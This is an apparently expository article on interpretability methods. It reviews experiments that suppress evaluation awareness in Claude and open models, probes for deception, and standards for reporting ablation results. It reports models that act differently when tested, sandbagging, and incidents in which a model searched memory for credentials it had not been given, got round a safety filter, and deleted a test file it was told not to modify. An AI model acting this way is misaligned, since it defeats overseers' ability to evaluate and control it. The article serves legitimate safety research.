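| Check for general damage | Garbled transcripts excluded | Strength kept below the level that caused unusual outputs; biology questions | Strength kept below the level that caused unusual outputs |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes controls made from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The researchers made these controls in a similar way to the real vectors, and they are about the same size. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 corresponds to the average length of the activations in the middle layer.

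The main test was an automated audit, in which another model sets up scenarios and a grader scores the responses for misaligned behaviour. Only the vector called "Testing vs. Conversation" had a clear effect, much larger than those of the other three vectors and the random controls. It contrasts "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with a sentence in which the assistant is simply having a conversation. Suppressing it raised Opus 4.6's rate of misaligned behaviour from a low level to above the rates of the unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but below that of Sonnet 4.5.

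In its overview, Anthropic reports that suppressing "evaluation awareness representations" led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour. This describes the size of the effect accurately but is too broad, because three of the four representations had little effect. The other one had its largest effect on cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Subtracting it moves the model towards having a conversation with a user, which might make the model more compliant in general. Sentences that contrast conversing with a user and, say, completing an automated task, without mentioning testing, would control for this better than sentences about trains.

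Anthropic suggests instead that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be one way the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the model would also reason this way with a real malicious user, and suppressing the reasoning during testing would make the model look less safe than it is in deployment.

The experiments on Opus 4.6, unlike those on Sonnet 4.5, included a test of knowledge. Suppressing the test-awareness vectors did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The researchers included these questions to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities, but the result also suggests that the steering left this kind of knowledge intact. It is weaker evidence about performance on the long, multi-step tasks where misaligned behaviour rose, which steering may disrupt more easily.

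Anthropic reported similar results for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The steered model misbehaved moderately more often, mostly by cooperating with misuse, but still less often than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly, although no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. An automated process generated the contrasting prompts, and one of the three contrasts was between an agent that behaves differently when observed and one that doesn't. These prompts refer to conduct, so Anthropic's argument for Sonnet 4.5, that its prompt pairs never mention good or bad behaviour, may not apply here.

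The researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview rather than the one they released. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over the later stages of training, so the result is weaker evidence about the final model than about the version they tested.

In another experiment on Mythos Preview, researchers steered a feature for unsafe and risky code in a transcript where the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature reduced this behaviour because the model used ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model began to refuse the task. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A researcher who tried only one of these interventions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the feature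 does. The test-awareness experiments subtracted each vector at a single strength, so they can't show whether the effect would have grown, levelled off or reversed at other strengths.

### Whether the model stops noticing or only stops mentioning the test

Suppression could stop a model from writing about a test without making it less aware that it is being tested. Results from Opus 4.6 provide some evidence of this. On three tests of harmful behaviour by autonomous agents, including blackmail, suppression sometimes greatly reduced mentions of testing, but misaligned behaviour stayed near zero. That low rate is reassuring only if the model had also stopped recognising the tests.

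Anthropic checked this on the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. It sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. Suppressing "Testing vs. Conversation" almost eliminated verbalised awareness and substantially reduced unverbalised awareness, though the unverbalised rate remained fairly high. The model may therefore still have recognised the scenario as artificial when it showed near-zero misbehaviour on this test. The result on biology questions is limited as evidence against sandbagging for the same reason.

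The oracle's figures are hard to interpret too. If each of a response's 50 descriptions had a 2 percent chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, and the errors were independent, 64 percent of responses would count as aware from errors alone (1 - 0.98⁵⁰). The fall after steering would still be informative, but false alarms might account for part of the high remaining rate. Applying the same procedure to ordinary conversations would show how many false alarms to expect.

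Anthropic checked whether an activation verbaliser, which summarises activations in words, raised false alarms about evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. In the automated audits, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness of an evaluation and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using the model for programming, seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent, showed unverbalised awareness. This suggests that the verbaliser does not report such awareness everywhere. But the audits covered dramatic situations and the programming sessions mostly did not, so the subject matter could explain part of the difference. Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

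The researchers also built a probe by averaging the difference in activations between prompts that explicitly described a test and similar prompts that did not. They found the probe "somewhat noisy", and its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. They had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. But agreement on a few transcripts is weak support for either method unless one knows how often the two would agree by chance.

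Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 shows significantly more verbalised awareness of being tested than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. It describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

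### Test awareness or prompt format

Tests often differ from ordinary conversations in having multiple-choice options, formal wording or unusually tidy scenarios. A probe meant to detect that a model is being evaluated may detect these features instead. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues examined this problem in 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a preprint with no known replication.

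They first asked the models themselves to tell evaluation transcripts from real ones. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. They then varied the prompts' format and purpose separately, so that some deployment prompts looked like benchmark questions and some evaluation prompts looked casual. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It correctly classified over 90 percent of evaluation prompts in benchmark format, but also classified nearly all deployment prompts in that format as evaluations.

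The same problem appeared in individual features of a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. One feature's activation averaged 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. But it averaged 44.6 on casual evaluation prompts, 46.6 on one group of casual deployment prompts, and only 1.6 on evaluation prompts in benchmark format. A researcher who saw only the overall averages might have called it a test-awareness feature.

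Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models contain a representation of evaluation that doesn't depend on format. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the original prompts and tested it on altered ones. The model's own accuracy fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. This is less convincing than it sounds, because these alterations added the same instructions to the beginning or end of every prompt, so the probe could still detect any difference in wording between the original evaluation and deployment prompts.

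The dataset that separates format from purpose is a harder test. On ten Gemma models, probes reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer, but averaged only 0.46 to 0.60 across layers. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers by its score on the test data tends to give a high AUROC even when the layers contain little relevant information. Researchers could avoid this by using separate data to choose the layer.

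### Steering open models

Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once and repeated the procedure with random vectors. They tested whether the model could still tell evaluation transcripts from real ones, and how often it complied with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The first row of the table gives the change in AUROC. The last row gives the change in the gap between the share of evaluation transcripts and the share of real transcripts that the model called a test. Without steering, that gap was 11.5 points.

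| Intervention and measure | Learned vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Added: telling evaluations from real use (AUROC) | -0.123 | +0.009 |
| Added: compliance with harmful requests (points) | +7.5 | -2.5 |
| Subtracted: telling evaluations from real use (points) | -6.0 | -5.3 |

The paper states that random vectors reproduced none of the effects. This is broadly right for adding the vectors but not for subtracting them, which is what a developer does to suppress test awareness. Subtracting the random vector reduced the model's ability to tell the two kinds of transcript apart almost as much as subtracting the learned one, and both changes were statistically significant. One effect was specific to the learned vector, since subtracting it made the model less likely to call either kind of transcript a test, whereas subtracting the random vector made it more likely.

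Steering also slightly lowered scores on unrelated tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84.8 percent to 82.9 percent when the researchers subtracted the learned vector and to 81.8 percent when they added it. Accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6 and 1.2 points respectively. General damage this small probably doesn't explain all of the 7.5-point rise in compliance, especially since subtracting the vector made the model safer. But Nayan and colleagues give no capability scores for the random vectors, so it isn't clear whether those were equally disruptive.

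The safety effect is the opposite of what Anthropic found. Moving Llama away from "evaluation" made it comply with fewer harmful requests, while suppressing test awareness in the Claude models increased misaligned behaviour. One explanation is that "test" combines two ideas. A model may behave more carefully if it believes someone will grade it, but less carefully if it believes the situation is hypothetical and no one can be harmed.

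A vector made from prompts about fictional scenarios may have a different effect from one made from prompts about grading, even if researchers call both "evaluation awareness". Tests that changed the prompt's wording support this. Across 35 models, adding that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B, but compliance changed little in most models.

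Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effect of test awareness on safety varied between models in both size and direction. They used linear probes to find awareness-related activations in open reasoning models, then steered the models towards or away from awareness. Nayan and colleagues, citing that study, report that steering the reasoning model QwQ-32B in one direction raised the share of responses that mentioned a test from 17.8 to 58.0 percent, and steering it in the other reduced the share to 0.8 percent. These large changes show that steering controls what the model writes about tests, but they don't show how a change in awareness would affect its safety. Because that effect varies between models, developers have to measure it separately for each one.

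### A model with a known answer

In all these experiments, nobody knows how the model would behave if it believed it was in deployment. Hua, Qin and colleagues addressed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025, later at ICLR 2026) by training a model to behave differently in tests. They first trained it on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means it is being tested. They then reinforced the use of type hints in evaluation settings.

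The researchers made a steering vector from the model as it was before this training and used it to push the trained model away from test awareness. The trained model then wrote code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random vectors alone, because the researchers knew which behaviour successful suppression should produce. Because the vector came from the original model, it also could not have captured the habit they trained in later.

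The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Using type hints is a simple, harmless habit, and the researchers had explicitly taught the model to connect it with being tested. A model that learned to recognise tests by itself might use several cues and respond to each differently. Opus 4.6 may be such a model. Two of its four vectors came from Hua and colleagues' prompts, and both had much smaller effects than the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector. Either the behaviour of Opus 4.6 depends little on what those prompts capture, or the vectors miss the way the model represents a test. Without a known answer to check against, the small effects can't show which explanation is right.

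### Probes for deception

A developer could run a probe for deception on a model's responses and investigate those with high scores. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately performed badly on safety tests.

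Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The probe transferred well to scenarios unlike its training data, but the researchers do not consider this performance good enough for a robust defence.

False alarms are one reason. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the probe catches 95 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 100,000 responses, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. That share could be lower in practice, because the 1 percent figure comes from chats unrelated to deception. A probe might also respond to a story about a liar or an honest report of fraud. As with truth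 probes, only examples that separate the topic of deception from actual deception can rule this out.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers currently lack the cases they need to test such a detector, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken. A model that lies on instruction is doing what the user asked, and a probe trained on its responses may learn to detect the instruction or the role instead of an intention to mislead. Adding more examples of the same kind would make the probe's score more precise but would not show what the probe detects.

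In one case, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a program, so the model left a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations became active as it wrote the workaround, but the activation verbaliser described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. Taken alone, the active features might look like evidence of deceit.

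The two methods also disagreed when Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser's output mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, but the researchers found no autoencoder feature for grader awareness. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoders were too limited to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the verbaliser could have been picking up the prompt's statement that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass. The researchers did not test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behaviour.

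## How to report a probe or ablation result

Researchers can run a sound experiment and still describe it too broadly. For example, Anthropic's overview of Claude Opus 4.6 attributed an effect to "evaluation awareness representations" when it came mostly from one of four vectors. A careful report limits each claim to what the evidence supports and states the details the result depends on.

### Evidence and wording for each claim

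The table uses grammatical number as its example, with invented figures.

| Claim | Least evidence required | Wording it permits | Wording it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | On new data, a stated family of probes beats the majority baseline and a control task | "A linear probe predicts number from layer 8 with 95 percent accuracy" | "The model knows the subject's number" |
| Used | Changing the encoding changes the output as predicted, and more than matched controls do | "Reversing these directions makes the model choose the wrong verb form" | "The model needs these directions" |
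| Needed | The ablation passes a refit check, does more harm than matched controls, and does so with more than one replacement value | "With no linearly decodable number information left at layer 8, agreement fell by 30 points" | "The model can't do agreement without layer 8" |
| Specific | The ablation does little harm to other tasks that are about as fragile, or another ablation has the opposite pattern of effects | "Agreement fell by 30 points, and each of five other tasks by less than 3" | "This is the agreement direction" |

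A researcher who attributes a probe's accuracy to training also has to run the probe on networks with randomly reset weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. If the classes differ in wording, the probe has to beat a classifier that uses only the text. A researcher who claims that the model normally uses a direction needs some check for hidden pathways, especially if they found the direction by optimising its effect on the output.

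A report that a neuron is "needed" applies only to the network as trained. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that ablation disables a neuron in a network that learned to work with it, so the result can't show whether a network has to learn such neurons at all. To test that, they had earlier trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some classes more than others. The networks worked with little selectivity, and some performed better.

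### What to state

Another researcher should be able to repeat the experiment from the report and see which alternative explanations remain. The report should state:

- The probe's family, its penalty on large weights, its training data, and whether the researcher standardised the activations first.
- The layer, the token position and the exact tensor, such as the residual stream before or after normalisation, for both the probe and the ablation.
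- How the researcher chose the layer, on which data, and how many layers were candidates.
- The replacement value and, if it is an average, the inputs that went into it.
- The size of the change to the activations, for the real intervention and for each control.
- The number of controls, how the researcher made them, what they match, and the range of their effects as well as the average.
- The score on each unrelated task, before and after the ablation.
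- What varied between random seeds (the probe, the data sample or the network itself), with an interval for every main result.

The confidence interval has to reflect the number of independent observations. If each question appears in four conversations, those conversations are not independent, so the researcher should resample questions rather than conversations.

### A study that set its thresholds in advance

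In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind capitulation, which occurs when a chat model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. The study is a November 2026 preprint with no known replication. It covers 568 factual questions and eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers published their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data.

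They used questions on which a model gave in to some objections and held firm against others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in. The mean of these differences was the candidate direction. It then had to pass a validation gate with two conditions:

- It separates the two outcomes with an AUROC of at least 0.70, where the researchers score each question with a direction fitted to the other questions.
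- Its AUROC exceeds the average from 20 runs with shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations.

The positive control used the same procedure to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. The direction's AUROC was 1.000 in every model, so the procedure can find a direction. But an objection is an obvious difference in the text, so this doesn't show that the procedure would detect a weak signal.

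Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate. The researchers then projected the direction out at every layer in three models and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer on new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Switches before ablation (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0 | -2.1 (-5.9 to +2.1) |
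| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8 | -4.8 (-8.3 to -1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2 | +1.4 (-2.0 to +4.8) |

The rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have reported it as a capitulation direction. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated it as a negative control, because a change in behaviour could mean that the ablation disturbs models in some general way. Ablating it had no clear effect, so they conclude that the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B removed a specific mechanism.

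This control is weaker than it looks because it was run on a different model. Removing an irrelevant direction from Qwen2.5-7B might also reduce switching, and only a control in that model could rule this out. The paper reports no refit check and no results on unrelated tasks, so its evidence supports calling the direction "used" in this one model, but not "needed" or "specific".

The direction may also partly encode the wording of the objection. Each question appeared once with each of four types of objection, so whenever a model gave in once and held firm once on the same question, the two objections were of different types. To check this, the researchers afterwards computed a separate direction for each type. These directions all pointed partly the same way, so the main direction is unlikely to encode only the type of objection.

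They also describe five measurement hazards:

- Numerical precision. Running a model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones changed 10 to 12 percent of the outcome labels.
- Merging two outcomes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain objections caused more switches to a wrong answer than emotional ones. When the researchers also counted cases where the model withdrew its answer without giving another, the comparison pointed the other way, though that difference was not significant.
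- Paraphrases that change the task. Some versions of the objections left out the request to reconsider. When told that its friends disagreed, for example, a model might reply that it has no friends. Such replies made up 50 to 99 percent of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.
- The software used for interventions. It made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13 percent of conversations, compared with under 1 percent in the software for ordinary runs. The rate was the same with and without the ablation, so it did not bias the comparison.
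- Thresholds that assume a normal distribution. The best attention head in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.840, above the threshold of 0.821 that corrected for searching 784 heads. But it failed a simpler threshold of 0.924, because shuffled labels occasionally gave that head extreme scores, which inflated the standard deviation.

A report should state the numerical precision, the software and the rules for scoring answers. Researchers should run the intact model in the same software as the ablated one, as Aamir and Bin Adil did.

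### Null results and equivalence tests

A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large effect, especially if the sample is small. Aamir and Bin Adil write that ablating the rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B "moves nothing", but the interval runs from -5.9 to +2.1 points, which includes the 4.8-point fall that they call a real effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

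An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin δ before seeing the results and claims equivalence only if

-δ < lower limit and upper limit < δ

where the limits are those of the 90 percent interval for the effect. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against effects of -δ or below and one against effects of +δ or above. The comparison of ablated blocks with shuffled controls in MambaVision worked this way, with a margin of 0.10 points.

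Suppose the margin for the capitulation study is 4.8 points. If the errors are roughly normal, the 90 percent interval for Llama-3.1-8B runs from about -1.5 to +4.3, which is inside the margin. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B runs from about -5.3 to +1.4, which extends beyond it. The Llama result rules out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, while the Qwen2.5-1.5B result is inconclusive. If the margin were half as large, both results would be inconclusive.

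The verdict can also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting value. A fall of 4.8 points from 17.8 percent is a reduction of 27 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started at 24.0 percent, the same proportional reduction would be 6.5 points, which the interval excludes. A researcher who chose between the two measures after seeing the data could therefore get either verdict.

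A significant effect in one model and a non-significant one in another also don't show that the models differ. The effects in the two Qwen models are 2.7 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7, so chance could easily explain it. The effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are 6.2 points apart, with a standard error of about 2.5, which is better evidence of a difference. The paper's broader conclusion, that probe quality predicts whether the probe's direction affects behaviour, is based on these three models.

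### Whether the control did anything

When a control ablation has no effect on behaviour, the code may have failed to apply it, or the change may have been too small to matter. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, checked this by comparing the generated texts. The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sometimes asked for clarification instead of answering when it received requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as writing an unkind message.

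A linear probe on the model's activations just before its response predicted which of two behaviors it would show, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 (chance is 0.5). The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had only read the prompts. Much of the accuracy therefore came from differences between the prompts that any competent model might encode.

Jalal-Kamali computed a direction from half of the 100 prompts, projected it out at all 80 layers, and tested the model on the other half, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. A random direction served as the control.

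| Direction removed | Requests for clarification, first test (of 50) | Requests for clarification, second test (of 50) | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 | – |
| Fitted direction | 9 | 5 | 50 and 50 |
| Random direction | 19 | 23 | 42 and 44 |

In the first test, removing the random direction altered 42 of 50 texts but hardly changed how often the model asked for clarification. The control's small effect on behaviour therefore did not come from a failure to apply it. Counting changed texts takes almost no extra work because the researcher has already generated them.

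But an active control may still change the activations much less than the ablation it is compared with. Jalal-Kamali describes the random direction as having equal norm, but, as with Hao and Linzen's random directions in BERT, this doesn't make the changes to the activations equal. Activations in the layer the fitted direction came from have 8,192 numbers and a typical norm of 12.1, so removing a random direction changes them by only about 12.1/√8192, or 0.13. Removing the fitted direction probably changes them much more. Even a tiny change can alter one word, after which the rest of the text diverges, so the number of changed texts is a poor measure of the size of the change. A control that changes the activations by the same amount as the ablation would be a fairer comparison.

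The baseline also matters, as the steering experiment shows. According to the paper's abstract, injecting the direction raised the rate of asking for clarification from 0 to 86 percent, but the 0 percent comes from steering the model strongly the opposite way. The unsteered model asked for clarification on 40 percent of the test prompts, so adding the direction raised the rate by 46 points. The direction clearly affects the behaviour, though the paper is a preprint with no known replication.

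### Published guidance and its disagreements

Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and they show how by revising one hypothesis several times. The first version, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to test. A better version is that ablating such neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest version is that ablating curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing directions spread across many neurons does more damage. It still needs a control for activation size, because the most selective neurons may also have the largest activations, and setting larger activations to zero changes the network more.

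*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring parts of the original activations. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads.

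"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends replacing words in the input rather than adding noise, because noise can put the network in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. It also recommends measuring the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, since the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to a similar measure in their reply to Makelov and colleagues, because it can change a lot while the answer stays the same. Reporting both the score difference and the share of answers that switch avoids having to choose between them.

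Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory experiments, which look for relevant components, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis about them. They suggest pairs of prompts with small differences for exploring, and a wide range of prompts that varies everything in the hypothesis for confirming. They also warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. A report should state whether each result came from an exploratory or a confirmatory experiment.

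An ablation score is hard to interpret unless the report states what replaced the original activations, because zero ablation and mean ablation can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from other prompts to zeros or averages. In their long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask only for "reference values" and leave the choice open.

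The survey proposes scores for necessity and specificity, along with comparisons against random components of the same number:

necessity = 1 - (performance after ablation / performance before)

specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects| on the target and the control tasks

Necessity and specificity scores can both mislead. If an ablation lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 50 percent on a task with two possible answers, the model has completely lost the ability, but the necessity score, which is the fraction of accuracy lost, is only 0.44. Measuring accuracy above chance would give a score of 1. The specificity score, which is the drop on the target task divided by the total drop across all tasks, depends on how many control tasks the researcher includes. An ablation that lowers accuracy by 30 points on the target task and 3 points on each control task scores 0.91 with one control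 task and 0.50 with ten. Reporting the effect on each task separately avoids this problem.

Sources agree that a probe alone can't show that a model uses a property. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also describe probes as detecting correlations rather than causal variables. Sources agree less about what a probe can show. Barez and colleagues allow a researcher to say that a property "is encoded". *Case Study*, a web page that rates probing against validity criteria, allows only "decodable", because a property may be easy to read from activations without the network having any particular encoding of it. "Decodable" is safer, since readers may take "encoded" to mean that the network computed the property.

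According to *Case Study*, low probe accuracy would count against the claim that the model represents the property, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. Experiments on OthelloGPT support Barez and colleagues, because linear probes did poorly until researchers labelled the board differently. Low accuracy therefore counts against the narrower claim that this family of probes can read the property as labelled.

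A report should still describe a property as "decodable" when a control task shows that the probe is highly selective, because a probe that relies on neighbouring words can also be highly selective. Barez and colleagues are less cautious and take high selectivity to indicate that the activations "genuinely encode" the property.

### What full controls cost

Suppose a researcher ablates one direction and tests the effect on 500 examples. This takes 1,000 runs of the model, 500 intact and 500 ablated. Adding four unrelated tasks of the same size, ten control directions and a second replacement value raises the number of ablated runs to 11 × 2 × 5 × 500 = 55,000 and the number of intact runs to 2,500. Repeating everything on five separately trained networks would take five times as many runs, plus the cost of training the networks, which only a few developers could afford for a large model.

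Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full evaluation may be too expensive for large-scale studies. Cost also limited the capitulation study. Qwen2.5-14B passed the gate, so the plan required an ablation, but the researchers postponed it under a spending rule they had set in advance. They report the postponement, so readers know that the result is missing because of cost and not because it was unwelcome. They also predict that the ablation would have no effect.

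Several checks take little compute. A shuffled-label check only requires training new probes on saved activations, and a surface-text baseline doesn't use the network. A refit check takes one more pass through the data with the ablation in place. Researchers with limited resources can run these first, then use what remains for several matched controls and at least one unrelated task in the same format as the target. They should claim only what the controls they ran can support.

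### An invented result, written twice

The following experiment is invented. A researcher studies whether a chat model notices false premises, as in "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?", and corrects them. The first report overclaims:

> The model represents false premises as a single direction in layer 18, which our probe reads with 94 percent accuracy. Removing this direction disables the model's ability to detect false premises but has no effect on mathematics (p = 0.27), so the direction is specific to false premises.

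A probe's accuracy can't show that the property has a single direction. "Disables" gives no figures, and the p-value does not show that mathematics was unaffected. The corrected report uses the same experiment:

> A linear probe with weight decay, trained on 4,000 questions, predicted whether a question contained a false premise with 94 percent accuracy on 1,000 questions about new topics. Guessing would give 50 percent, a classifier that saw only the words reached 81 percent, and probes on ten randomly reset copies of the model reached 70 to 74 percent. The probe read the residual stream after layer 18, at the question's last token. The researcher chose this layer from 32 candidates using separate data. The researcher then set the activation's position along the probe's direction, at the same layer and token, to its average over 10,000 ordinary questions. On 600 new questions with false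 premises, the share that the model corrected fell by 21 points, from 72 to 51 percent (95 percent interval for the loss, 17 to 25 points). Twenty control directions that changed the activations by the same average amount caused losses of 0 to 6 points, so the model's behaviour is sensitive to the probe's direction in particular. A new probe still predicted false premises with 88 percent accuracy after the ablation, so the experiment does not show whether the model needs this information. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell by 2 points. The 90 percent interval, from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1, extends beyond the 3-point margin that the researcher set in advance, so the effect on mathematics is uncertain. All results come from one trained model.
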